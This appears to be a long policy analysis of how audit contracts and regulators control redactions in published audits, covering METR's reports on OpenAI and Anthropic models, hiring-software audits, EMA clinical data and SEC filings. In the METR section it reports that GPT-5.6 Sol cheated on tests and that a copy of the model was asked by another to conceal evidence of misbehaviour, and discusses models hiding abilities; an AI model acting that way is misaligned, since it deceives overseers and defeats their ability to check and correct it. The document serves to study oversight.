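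METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic in its published work. It called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate, caught the miscounted survey response, and said at the top of its November assessment that most of the best evidence was missing. It has been milder about redactions. In the 2025 and Opus 4.6 reviews, where it assessed individual redactions, it did not call any of them wholly unjustified. Anthropic may have redacted reasonably, or METR may have given it the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Outsiders can't tell which without reading the redacted passages.

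## Contracts that decide whether the auditor may publish

Where no law requires a company to publish its audit, the company's contract with the auditor determines what the public may read. Besides METR's arrangements with Anthropic, auditors have worked under terms ranging from a right to publish any result to a ban on publishing anything without the company's written approval.

### Five clauses and what they do

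If an auditor finds that a company's hiring software rejects too many older applicants, five clauses in the audit contract largely determine whether the public learns of it.

- Ownership: if the company owns the report, the auditor needs the company's permission to publish its own work.
- Publication right: the auditor may publish whatever the result, usually with an exception for confidential material.
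- Review period: the company has a fixed number of days to flag confidential text or factual errors, after which the auditor may publish. Without a deadline, the company can hold up a report by not answering.
- Veto: the auditor may publish nothing until the company approves.
- Withdrawal: the auditor may stop work and tell the public that it has stopped, and why. An auditor who may leave but not explain gives the public no warning.

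Almost every contract lets the company check a draft for secrets, and this check can easily become control over the findings. If the company can only flag text, then to get the finding about older applicants removed it has to persuade the auditor that the finding is a secret, which it plainly isn't. If the auditor needs the company's approval to publish, the company can withhold it until the auditor offers a milder sentence, and a cautious auditor may write the milder sentence from the start.

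The definition of "confidential" can have the same effect. Some contracts apply the word to everything the auditor learns through its access. But an auditor needs access to find things that outsiders can't, so this definition makes its most useful findings confidential.

### pymetrics: a right to publish any result

The startup pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants by having them play twelve short games. It told employers that its models satisfied the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that each racial, ethnic or gender group should pass at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University checked this claim against the company's source code.

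*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the contract that the university and pymetrics signed that March. The auditors could publish their results "regardless of the outcome", and the nondisclosure agreement covered only the company's source code, datasets and internal documents. If the auditors found a problem, they had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix it before discussing it in public. They took this rule from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a product usually gives the maker time to repair it.

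Pymetrics could also read the auditors' documents before publication, but the auditors kept "final editorial discretion", according to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), a peer-reviewed paper that the four auditors later wrote with four pymetrics employees. To keep money from influencing the result, pymetrics paid the university through a grant, and the last instalment arrived before the auditors delivered their findings.

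Outsiders can check these terms on the web page *Algorithm Audits*, where lead auditor Christo Wilson published the contract, the budget, the work plan and his promise not to take a job with a competitor of pymetrics.

The published audit report has one large redaction, a section on how pymetrics trained its models. A note in its place says the auditors removed the section at the company's request and that it contained proprietary information, which the contract protects. The note refers readers to the peer-reviewed paper for a version without that information. The paper reports that pymetrics typically trained a model on the game results of 50 to 100 strong employees at the client company. It then tested the model for bias on more than 10,000 players who had given their race and gender.

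This redaction is close to the best possible because readers know who asked for it, who made it and which rule allowed it, and they have a substitute for the missing text.

The publication terms could not make up for two limits that the auditors accepted before starting. They agreed not to dispute pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, and not to test groups that combine race and gender, such as Black men. There were reasons for both limits, since US regulators had proposed the rule and did not treat the combined groups as protected categories. The auditors disclosed the limits, which still gave pymetrics some influence over a report it could not edit.

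The contract did not let pymetrics block publication of a damaging result, but the software passed the audit, so the auditors had no such result to publish. The contract shows that at least one company would accept these terms, but not how well they work when an auditor relies on them against its client.

### HireVue: an auditor who could not comment

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In April and May 2020 the consultancy ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA's eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

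The audit was much shallower than the one at pymetrics. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and it read HireVue's documentation. It did not analyse the software's code or training data, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. It also relied on HireVue's account of which planned fixes were complete.

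HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited ORCAA's access in any way, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people. ORCAA's report describes its method in similar terms and mentions no refusal of access.

The limits on using the report caused more trouble. VentureBeat reported that when HireVue released it in January 2021, readers had to sign a legal agreement before opening it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls this a nondisclosure agreement, while HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report publicly available. Both descriptions could be accurate if anyone willing to sign could read the report. But if the agreement barred readers from repeating the report's contents, they could not have quoted it to correct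 HireVue's account of it.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case". This needed correcting, because ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" and that the audit did not cover the assessments HireVue builds for individual clients. Zuloaga defended the company's wording by saying that the audited assessment overlapped substantially with those that most candidates take. HireVue's chief executive also denied misdescribing the audit.

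Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. The Markup did not explain why, but reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. HireVue could therefore quote ORCAA's most favorable sentence in its publicity while O'Neil, who was best placed to add the caveats, stayed silent. The Northeastern auditors had avoided this problem by keeping the right to "speak and publish" about their work. ORCAA's report does not describe its publication terms, so readers cannot tell what O'Neil had agreed to.

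By April 2022 the full report was available for download on HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). This let anyone compare it with the press release, but the news coverage was already more than a year old.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

Contracts for testing frontier models are rarely public, but in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release.

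A tester may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication if it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and if OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand. The approval requirement gives OpenAI a veto. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for it.

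Even without the veto, the definition of confidential information would leave a tester little to publish. It covers the tester's own "work product", the terms of the agreement, and whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's technology or business through the work. A tester who found before release that a model lies to its users would have to treat that result as OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI refused approval and the tester resigned in protest, the tester still could not freely publish its draft or describe any terms that OpenAI had not made public.

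In one contract excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time to delay a warning about an AI model, given that METR's reports on GPT-5 and a later related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are less than 11 months apart.

The excerpts are "illustrative" and use different names for the tester, so they probably come from more than one contract. Some testers may have better or worse terms. But OpenAI described much the same system in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Evaluators could publish tests of a released model without approval, but they needed approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI sometimes wrote its own summary of an evaluator's findings and showed it to the evaluator before publishing. It also kept the "final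 say" over what went into its system cards.

An evaluator whose finding OpenAI blocked is still free to test released models, and could try to reproduce the finding on the public product. This works for an ordinary failure, such as a model that gives dangerous instructions to any customer who asks in the right way, but not for results that depend on special access. OpenAI has let some testers use models with fewer safeguards or read a model's raw reasoning, and the public product offers neither.

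The same survey shows how little is known about other developers' terms. Elon Musk's xAI had not commissioned outside testing of its model before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected four publication arrangements, including publication without its approval and a promise to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. It declined to name the evaluators and did not explain which terms applied to each.

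### METR's GPT-5 report and what OpenAI's review removed

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed the report. METR judged that further small improvements to such models were unlikely to let them automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control.

METR employee Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted:

- details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist", on which OpenAI had answered METR's questions about the model;
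- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. There is no reason to doubt this, but it shows only that OpenAI did not change METR's mind. The checklist is important because readers also need to know whether they can judge METR's reasoning without the missing text. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its test results were not misleading.

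The exact wording could affect how much confidence those answers deserve. If METR asked whether training had taught the model to hide its abilities, for example, "no" would be a strong assurance, but "we are not aware of any such training" would leave room for something OpenAI had not looked for. METR could take that difference into account because it had read the answers. Readers could not, so the redaction may have mattered to them even though it changed nothing for METR.

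METR disclosed more in its next report of this kind, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. The report includes a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified. OpenAI assured METR, for instance, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results. One entry reads only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions".

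That entry concerns a forecast of the longest software tasks OpenAI's models could handle six months later, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's published calculation gave a worst case of about 13 hours for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and wrote that confidential information from OpenAI, which readers cannot check, supported this choice.

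According to the same report, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR understood informally that the team would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published the report on 19 November, so the review did not delay publication for long.

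METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same terms in June 2026, and OpenAI approved the report with its unfavourable findings included. METR found that the model cheated on its tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In the same report, METR disclosed that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

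This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has kept to the informal understanding. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, since METR's overall conclusions in these reports were reassuring. An informal understanding depends on the people who reached it. If OpenAI wants only to keep its secrets out of the reports, it could put that limit in the contract, and its communications staff would have no obvious need to approve the text.

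If a METR report were blocked, it would be hard to replace with a less formal warning. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not comment on AI developers using non-public information. This is sensible for an organisation that several competing companies trust with their secrets, but it makes the official report almost the only way for METR's findings to reach the public.

### What auditing standards and proposals ask for

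The Yellow Book, published by the US Government Accountability Office, sets standards for audits of American government bodies and programmes. It does not bind AI auditors, but it directly addresses the problem in the GPT-5 report. It requires auditors who leave out confidential or sensitive information to disclose the omission and explain why. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal wrongdoing, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

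METR satisfied the first of these duties reasonably well by attaching a note on OpenAI's review and later listing the redactions. The second requires more than an assurance that the auditor's own view stayed the same. METR would have had to consider how a reader would understand "OpenAI answered our questions" without seeing the answers, and perhaps add a sentence on how firm those answers were. An auditor can only do this if it controls the wording, so the Yellow Book's rule would be hard to follow under a contract with a veto.

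Brookings recommends contract terms close to those at pymetrics. The auditor would have complete independence in reporting its results, except for narrow categories of proprietary information agreed on by both sides, and the company would pay before it saw the findings. Because both sides would agree on the categories before the audit produced any findings, the company couldn't design an exception around an embarrassing result.

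Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept weaker ones. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. The company would get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over conclusions. For example, if the auditor had written that a filter missed 14 of 40 dangerous requests and the company could show that it was 14 of 400, the auditor should change the number but would not have to change its judgment from "inadequate" to "improving".

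Brundage and colleagues would allow "auditors and companies" to publish summarised or redacted versions of audit reports, but the summary of their proposal does not specify who decides when the two disagree. They also propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might discipline an auditor that let a client rewrite its findings.

### Should the auditor have the last word?

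The main argument for auditor control is that the auditor knows which evidence its conclusions depend on and has less to lose than the company when the findings are bad. A company that wants a passage removed would have to give the auditor a reason, which the auditor could check against the passage. This happened at pymetrics, which asked for a redaction that the auditors made and explained.

The company knows more than the auditor about commercial harm, and METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to review reports for accidental disclosures. These are reasons to let the company flag text and explain the danger of publishing it, but they don't justify a veto over the rest of the report.

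Legal liability is a more serious difficulty. An auditor who publishes a trade secret by mistake cannot make it secret again, and the company could sue for breach of contract. Few nonprofits or university departments could afford to lose such a case against a frontier developer. An auditor with the final say over redactions might therefore remove whatever the company's lawyers objected to, which would in practice give the company back its veto.

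Auditors face little legal pressure to reveal more. Brookings points out that financial auditors can be liable if their negligence enables fraud, but that an algorithm auditor who wrongly cleared a company's software of discrimination would not share the company's liability unless their contract provided for it. An auditor therefore risks much more by revealing too much than by revealing too little. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, which would reduce this imbalance.

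Auditors who work without a company's consent avoid the contract but face other legal risks. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data about their systems.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies would refuse access. Lawyers have told O'Neil that if an audit found a problem their company couldn't fix, the company would lose "plausible deniability". She told The Markup that this is the most common reason she doesn't get a job. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told the same outlet that she had turned down audits because the companies demanded to review them before publication. Her refusals protected her independence, but they did not give the public an audit, and the companies were free to hire someone less strict.

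Access can still be valuable when the company can veto publication. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access had helped METR do a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models. OpenAI might have given the same access without a right of approval, but nobody has tested this. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It could therefore refuse such terms without losing a fee, but it would lose the access and the public would lose the evaluation.

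The pymetrics contract shows that companies do not always refuse such terms. However, pymetrics was a startup that advertised its fairness, so an audit it could not control was more useful to it as proof of that fairness. A frontier developer that already has hundreds of millions of users gains less from a good report and has more to lose if the report is bad.

An enforced legal duty to undergo audits would weaken a company's threat to refuse one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, yet Gerchick (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Some of the other companies may not have used such tools for jobs in the city, so the figure does not measure how many broke the law. Illinois lawmakers made audits compulsory for large AI developers, so they had much less reason to fear that developers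 would refuse access, but they still let developers decide what to redact.

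## Regulators that rule on redactions before publication: medicines and company filings

None of the arrangements described so far requires a regulator to agree before a company withholds text. The European Commission, for example, reviews platforms' redactions only after the platforms publish. There are therefore no figures from AI audits on the effect of prior approval, but there are some from the older fields of medicines and company filings. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, rules on every commercial redaction that drug companies propose in their clinical reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises companies with publicly traded shares, used to rule on redactions in those companies' contracts. In 2019 it let companies make most of these redactions without asking first, so researchers could compare the years before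 and after.

### How EMA rules on a redaction

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU sends EMA detailed reports on its trials in patients. Under Policy 0070, which EMA's board adopted in 2014, the agency publishes these reports. A company may redact "commercially confidential information", which EMA defines as information that is not publicly available and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) describes the first year of publication, when the procedure ran as follows:

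1. EMA contacted the company six months before its redaction proposal was due.
2. The company sent in the reports with its proposed redactions labelled, and a table justifying each one. It also had to declare that the documents were a true and complete copy of the originals.
3. EMA checked that the package was complete, then accepted or rejected each proposal.
4. The company prepared a final version that followed EMA's rulings.
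5. EMA checked the final version and published it.

EMA answers each of the company's claims in the same table where the company gives its reasons. A company can contest a ruling, and EMA's question-and-answer document for companies, *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*, has an entry for those that disagree.

EMA can catch omissions that companies don't disclose, because it already holds the complete reports they submitted to get their medicines approved. In the first year, EMA found that some companies had removed pages that belonged in the public version, and it made them submit new final packages.

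Of the 54 dossiers that EMA published that year, 14 had failed the initial check, most often because the company had named its files wrongly. At the final check, 19 failed, and in some of these the company had not correctly applied EMA's rulings on commercial redactions. So a regulator that rules on redactions but leaves the company to edit the document must also check the edits.

### Why EMA rejected three proposals in four

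EMA's first-year figures cover commercial redactions at several levels:

| | Published | With proposed redactions | With accepted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossiers | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | Not reported | 134 |

Companies proposed 454 redactions, counting each piece of information once per document even if it appeared several times. EMA accepted 24 per cent and rejected the rest.

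The rejection rate could mean that companies claimed too much, that EMA was strict, or that companies had real secrets and explained them badly. EMA's reasons for the 345 rejections help to separate these explanations, although it could give more than one reason for each:

- insufficient justification: 216;
- information already public: 172;
- no innovative feature: 61;
- public interest in disclosure: 57;
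- irrelevant justification: 50.

In half of the rejections, the company had tried to redact information that was already public, so the regulator's strictness cannot explain them. The companies were not necessarily dishonest, as EMA concluded that they were not routinely checking what was public before they filed. The 216 rejections for insufficient justification are harder to interpret, because they would include any case where the information was legitimately secret but the company justified the redaction poorly. EMA's willingness to put the public interest first shows most clearly in the 57 rejections on that ground, about a sixth of the total.

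The accepted proposals look like ordinary trade secrets. The largest group, 39, concerned the exact quantities of ingredients in a product, while 24 concerned laboratory methods and 18 concerned plans for future development. Companies had some reason to worry about disclosing such details. In EMA's 2017 survey of its website users, about two-thirds of the 131 respondents had ties to the drug industry, and some of them used the site to track competitors.

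Companies asked for few commercial redactions, so EMA's often-cited result that only 0.01 per cent of the pages contained them is less impressive than it seems. The 109 accepted proposals affected 134 pages. If the rejected ones would have affected about as many pages each, accepting every proposal would have led to redactions on about 560 pages, or 0.04 per cent. Companies may have asked for little because they expected EMA to check, or because most of a clinical report contains nothing a competitor could use. The first-year figures don't show which explanation is right, because there was no earlier year in which companies had redacted the same reports without review.

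The page count also leaves out personal data, which companies redacted far more heavily. EMA's guidance lets each company choose how to protect patients' identities and makes it responsible for the result. In half of the dossiers, the company removed all case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients. In 11 of them, it removed adverse reactions (harms patients suffered during the trial) throughout the reports. EMA warned that removing whole narratives makes the reports less useful to researchers and asked companies to justify doing so.

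Companies may not have abused their freedom, since clinical reports contain much more about patients than about secret methods, and patients' privacy is a better reason for redaction than most. Still, the difference shows that a regulator can review one ground strictly and leave most redactions unchecked. If a regulator reviewed only trade-secret redactions in AI audits, a developer could label a doubtful passage "cybersecurity" instead.

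### Delay, and the years when EMA published little

Policy 0070 originally required EMA to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine. The agency missed this target in the first year and blamed "limited resources". It began processing reports in July 2016, starting with medicines on which its expert committee had given opinions in September 2015, so it was already ten months behind. EMA's report does not give the number of staff who did the work, but it records that 33 companies accepted individual support with their first submissions, including 6 face-to-face meetings and 16 teleconferences. Those companies were twice as likely to pass the initial check as the six that declined.

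A much longer delay began at the end of 2018, when EMA stopped publishing most clinical reports because Brexit forced it to move from London to the Netherlands. The COVID-19 pandemic prolonged the interruption, although EMA still published reports on COVID-19 medicines. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency restarted with medicines that contain new active substances and on which its committee had given an opinion from September 2023 onwards. The restart therefore did not cover medicines that the committee had assessed during the interruption.

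During those years the public got none of the missing reports, even in redacted form, unless someone requested a document under the EU's access law. The main danger of making publication wait for approval is that an overworked regulator can hold back a report more completely than a secretive company would.

The policy now operates on a larger scale than in its first year. Covington & Burling, a law firm, reported that EMA would extend it from April 2025 to further applications, including major changes to the approved use of a medicine. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* counts 5,370 documents from 92 dossiers that year, about as many as in 2024. According to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026), they ran to 2,439,274 pages, almost twice the first year's total. The 76 per cent rejection rate may be out of date, because companies have had years to learn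 what EMA rejects, and the annexes do not report how many commercial redactions it accepted.

According to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*, EMA also changed the deadline to 120 days after the committee's opinion, which comes before the Commission's decision. Covington & Burling describe a further extension that EMA announced in November 2024. The relaunched policy still requires a justification for each redaction, and EMA told companies that it would not accept redactions of entire paragraphs or pages.

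EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade association, had proposed that EMA review commercial redactions only when someone requested the document. That would have saved EMA the work of checking passages nobody wanted to read. But the 172 redactions of public information would have stayed in place until a reader complained, and readers can't tell that a passage is already public if they can't see it.

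### The SEC gives up advance approval

American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Before 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a contract had to send the SEC a confidential treatment request with the full contract, the reason for each redaction and the legal exemption that covered it. If the SEC refused, the company had to file the contract again without the redactions.

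The company filed the redacted contract together with its request, so this was not strictly approval before publication. The redacted text stayed hidden while SEC staff considered the request, but the company needed their agreement to keep it hidden.

Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact most contracts without asking the SEC first. At first they could remove information if it was "not material" and would probably cause competitive harm if disclosed. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would affect the total mix of information available to investors. The company must state on the contract's first page that it has been redacted and mark each gap with brackets. SEC staff review a selection of filings and may ask for the full contract and the company's reasons. If these don't justify the redactions, the staff may ask the company to file the missing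 text.

The change is a fairly clean experiment because the SEC kept the principles of what a company may redact and changed who decides first. The SEC can still see the full text, but only on request. A company that has to restore text does not have to tell readers why. The SEC reasoned that an explanation might make the restored passage seem more important than it was. That is probably true, but leaving out the explanation also spares the company embarrassment that might deter it from redacting too much next time.

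The main argument for the change was that the requests took too much money and staff time. One law firm reviewed seven requests it had handled since 2012 and found that legal fees ranged from about $35,000 to more than $200,000 per request. FedEx said its staff spent an average of 80 hours a quarter on redacted contracts and the accompanying requests. The Council of Institutional Investors and Public Citizen objected, warning that companies would redact much more than the SEC would have allowed.

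The SEC expected this to be rare, citing its own record. In fiscal years 2014 to 2018, it received about 6,500 requests, granted about 95 per cent of them and formally denied one request. Companies withdrew the rest, for instance because a deal had fallen through. In about 1 per cent of cases, they withdrew because SEC staff thought the information was probably material. In another 11 per cent, companies reduced their redactions after the staff objected, and the SEC then granted the request.

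These figures don't establish that the SEC was more lenient than EMA, because the two agencies counted different things. EMA counted individual pieces of information, while the SEC counted whole requests, each of which could contain many. SEC staff also negotiated before they ruled, so companies usually revised bad redactions. American companies had long had access to published guidance on what the staff would accept, while most companies in EMA's figures were making their first submission.

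### Redactions before and after 2019

Wilhelm and Byrne, in *Silent Treatment*, counted redacted contracts and similar documents by searching a database of SEC filings for the phrases that companies use to mark redactions. They found an average of 2,635 a year from 2012 to 2018 and 4,247 in 2022, an increase of 61 per cent. The total number of contracts on file did not increase as much. Redacted documents equalled 11 per cent of the main types of contract filing in 2018 and 19 per cent in 2022. In the years before the change, the share was never above 14 per cent.

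The required wording changed along with the rule, so Wilhelm and Byrne had to search for different phrases in the two periods, and the later search may simply have caught more. They also note that companies had become larger on average, and so may have had more sensitive contracts.

Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* describes how the SEC later loosened the test, in an amendment that took effect in 2021. Companies no longer have to show that disclosure would probably harm them, only that they treat the information as private and that it is not material. This change can't explain most of the increase, because the share of redacted documents had already reached 18 per cent in 2020.

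Academic researchers found a smaller effect. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) compared redacted with unredacted contracts. They found that redaction became 23 per cent more frequent after the rule changed, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), in which Yoon's university describes the study.

They also tried to find out whether the redacted text mattered to investors. Nobody outside the company could read it, so they measured share trading by company insiders, who could, just after each filing, using contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019. If the missing text was unimportant, insiders should have traded no more after a redacted contract than after a complete one, but they traded significantly more. The share price also took longer to reflect new information over the 253 trading days after a redacted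 filing, which suggests that investors lacked information they needed.

All of this happened while the SEC was still approving redactions, so prior approval had not kept important information in the public version. After 2019, insider trading around redacted contracts became more pronounced, but share prices adjusted no more slowly than before. Thompson and colleagues think the problem is partly the SEC's rule, whose two conditions they call "inherently contradictory". SMU Cox gives the example of a company that removed prices and quantities from a contract for aloe vera gel. Both a competitor and an investor trying to estimate the company's sales would want those figures.

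CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) reports a study that reached a similar conclusion about the older system. Requests that companies made when unusually few investors were betting against their shares tended to precede good results, as one would expect if the companies were protecting valuable secrets. But the researchers concluded that managers also used redactions to conceal bad news, even though each request had to go through the SEC.

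In the doctoral dissertation *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality*, Alferov (2026) repeated the work of Thompson and colleagues with a larger sample that covered the whole period up to the 2021 amendment, and found smaller increases in redaction and insider trading than they had. Alferov also found that companies did not redact more often after the SEC loosened the test in 2021. This fits Wilhelm and Byrne's figures and suggests that who decided on redactions mattered more than how the standard was worded.

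Han (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments*, found that before 2019, companies redacted more if they faced strong competition, which fits the protection of trade secrets, or if their annual reports were hard to read. After the 2019 change, the link with competition weakened and the link with needlessly complex reporting grew stronger. Companies that redacted more after 2019 were also more likely to adjust their business decisions later to improve their reported earnings, and their auditors charged them more. These are correlations, and a company with complicated affairs might redact more, write harder-to-read reports and pay higher audit fees without hiding anything improper. SMU Cox notes that profitable companies with high research spending, which have the most to protect, were among the most likely to start redacting after 2019.

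Together, the studies make it likely that companies redacted more once they no longer had to ask for approval, but the size of the increase is uncertain. None of the studies had a comparable group of companies that still needed approval, so other changes in those years could account for part of the increase. The studies also don't show how much of the additional redaction was improper. Wilhelm and Byrne point out that some companies had probably left harmless details in their contracts to avoid the legal fees, and began to redact them once doing so was free.

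The SEC's low refusal rate was still a poor guide to how much redaction would increase under the new system. Refusals and withdrawals together affected only about 5 per cent of requests, too few to explain even the 23 per cent increase. Most of the additional redactions must have been ones companies would not have requested under the old system, either because of the expense or because they expected an objection. Requiring review can therefore prevent many redactions even if the regulator rejects very few, so an AI regulator that approved almost every request could still be useful.

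### Volume and speed in AI audits

AI audit reports would be short enough for a regulator to rule on redactions before publication. If every platform audit in the first round under the Digital Services Act had been as long as X's, the reports would have totalled about 6,100 pages, less than 0.5 per cent of what EMA published in its first year. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, while drug companies proposed an average of 16 in the dossiers where they proposed any. Developers could also afford the legal costs. Even a $200,000 request would cost a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois 0.04 per cent of its yearly revenue, and a modest cost might discourage redactions that the developer doesn't need.

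Speed is a bigger problem. A clinical report stays useful for as long as doctors prescribe the medicine, so a delay of 120 days does limited damage. In AI, 120 days is more than a third of the time between METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and four times as long as Illinois gives developers to publish an audit report.

The SEC's old procedure suggests a way around this. A company could publish on time with its proposed redactions in place while the regulator considered them, so a slow regulator would delay only the disputed passages. The procedure would need a rule for cases the regulator never decides, and the right rule probably depends on the ground for redaction. Automatically restoring a passage after 60 days may be reasonable when the company claims a trade secret, but not when the passage explains how to make a pathogen.

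### Categories and expertise

EMA and the SEC also had an easier task because they dealt with familiar kinds of secrets. Drug regulators know that a product's exact composition is sensitive and that its published side effects are not. There is no comparable agreement about AI. Developers disagree about how much of their training methods to reveal, and a detail that seems harmless today could help someone evade a safeguard next year. EMA developed its guidance through successive rounds of discussion with industry as cases came in, and an AI regulator would probably have to build its categories the same way.

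An AI regulator could still do much of what EMA does. To reject redactions for its two most common reasons, EMA had to read the company's justification critically and search for information that was already public. The regulator could do both without being able to train a model. These checks would catch a developer that redacted a method described in its own research paper, or that gave only "commercial sensitivity" as its explanation.

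They would not settle cases where a fact is both a real secret and important to the reader. The SEC's reviewers faced this difficulty even with ordinary prices and quantities, and apparently allowed many such redactions. The difficulty is likely to be greater in AI, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. To rule on that evidence, a regulator would need staff who could tell how much it would help a competitor. EMA can draw on scientists who have already assessed the medicine, but a state attorney general has no such staff.

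Both agencies also dealt with documents written by the companies, sometimes with their business partners. A drug company can choose its words in a clinical report knowing that EMA will publish it. An audited company has no such control over its auditor's findings, so it has more reason to ask for redactions. A regulator could reject many of those requests quite easily, but companies would probably contest these rulings harder than drug companies contest a refusal to redact a laboratory method. EMA's first-year staffing would therefore be a poor guide to how many people the regulator needed.

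## Public bodies that examine AI systems themselves and choose what to publish

A public authority can also examine an AI system and write its own report. The authority then chooses what the public reads, and the company has no document to redact, unlike a drug company that sends the EMA its proposed deletions.

When a public body examines an AI system itself and chooses what to publish, it removes the conflict of interest in letting a company edit findings about itself, but it may have its own reasons for leaving things out. The law may forbid it to reveal what it learned from a company. It may need to keep its test questions secret, or want to hide its own mistakes. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a body that writes the public text from scratch rarely has to black anything out.

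### The Information Commissioner's audits of recruitment software

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that make or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*.

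All the audited companies had consented. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes the work as "upstream monitoring" of how companies develop and provide such tools, but does not explain how the ICO chose the individual companies or whether any refused. A company with serious problems has the most reason to refuse, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. The ICO could have imposed audits by serving an "assessment notice" under the Data Protection Act 2018, and that power probably makes companies more willing to consent.

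In November 2024 the ICO published one combined report with its main findings, case studies and examples of good practice. Its auditors had made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, by Hunton's count. The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation, according to the ICO (2024). One serious finding was that some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names (BCLP, *AI Tools in Recruitment*, 2024).

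The ICO did not name the companies. A rejected applicant who reads about this practice therefore can't find out whether such a tool screened her application, and an employer can't tell whether its supplier was at fault. The ICO instead gave employers questions to ask suppliers, so employers have to rely on the suppliers' answers.

Secrecy law probably explains some of this. Under section 132 of the Data Protection Act, ICO staff commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly disclose non-public information they obtained through their work about an identifiable business without lawful authority, such as the business's consent or a sufficient public interest. Removing the names means the information no longer relates to an identifiable business, so the ICO can describe a bad practice in some detail without asking the company's permission.

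Anonymity may also have made companies more willing to take part. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls the result an "unprecedented insight" into information that companies usually keep private. The public learned about the industry as a whole but nothing about any particular product.

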